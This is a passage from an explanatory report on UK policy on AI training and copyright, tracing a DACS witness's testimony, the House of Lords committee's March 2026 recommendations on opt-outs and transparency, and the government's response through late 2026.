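Selhi said copyright was already clear that using a work without permission infringes the owner's rights, but she did not address the legal difficulty of applying this to AI training. When the committee reported three months later, no UK court had decided whether it applied. Getty had sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. British copyright law does not usually govern copying done abroad, where most large models are trained. Ruling out an exception would preserve DACS's rights in Britain, but it would not by itself make a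 developer training models in California buy a licence.

Selhi mostly deferred to actors and performers on personality rights, which would let people control the use of their face or voice. She did cite the Artist's Resale Right, from her own field, as a precedent. It had been created through separate regulations, without amending the main copyright act, and she thought the UK could introduce other protections in the same way.

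She also complained that AI had "taken up a lot of oxygen" in DACS's conversations with government. She repeated the £12,500 figure for artists' earnings and said artists also lacked studio space and support as freelancers.

### The committee's report

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its findings on 6 March 2026 (*4th Report*, 2026). It concluded that UK copyright law did not need reform. It identified the problems as widespread unlicensed use and how little developers disclosed, according to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers (*Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report*, 2026).

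The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited Selhi by name several times. It quoted her on the companies waiting for the government and on the difference between content deals and licences. It also used her argument that rights holders need information before they can set a price, and it printed all ten points of the framework. It repeated her request that the government follow Australia, but not her claim that licensing there had picked up.

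The committee's main recommendations were close to what Selhi had asked for. It urged the government to rule out an exception with an opt-out and to make transparency a legal duty for large developers. It wanted a final decision on AI and copyright within 12 months. It also wanted ministers to find out whether collecting societies had the resources to create new licences.

The committee sought a compromise on confidentiality. It wanted public reports to be more informative than the summaries EU law requires. It also asked the government to explore having developers give a regulator further details in confidence, so that rights holders could ask the regulator whether a developer had used their work. This would answer part of Newton-Rex's objection, because artists could inquire without the developer's cooperation. The committee took the idea from a form in the EU's code of practice for AI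 developers and did not credit Selhi with it.

Her testimony clearly informed the report, but its separate effect is impossible to measure. The committee heard 21 witnesses and received 29 written submissions, and many of the creative organisations that gave evidence made the same requests.

### Government policy to late 2026

On 18 March 2026 the government laid its required report and impact assessment before Parliament (SCL, *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*, 2026). In the report, it formally dropped the opt-out as its preferred option.

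Nandy had announced that change of direction nearly three months before the hearing, so Selhi's evidence did not cause it. Her announcement came after the consultation had gone heavily against the government and more than 400 people from the creative industries had written to the prime minister in support of Kidron's amendments. The Museums Association's *Cultural industries must be protected from ‘danger’ of generative AI, says report* (2026) also describes the government as having already withdrawn its support when the Lords committee reported. The committee asked for a firmer commitment, as Selhi had in December. Without one, a government that has no preference can still return to an option later.

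The government responded to the committee in May. On 13 October, Dinenage wrote to a minister to ask what had still not been done on AI and copyright.

It is unconfirmed whether DACS has joined the CLA's training licence or any other since the hearing, or whether Selhi has changed her position on confidential disclosure.
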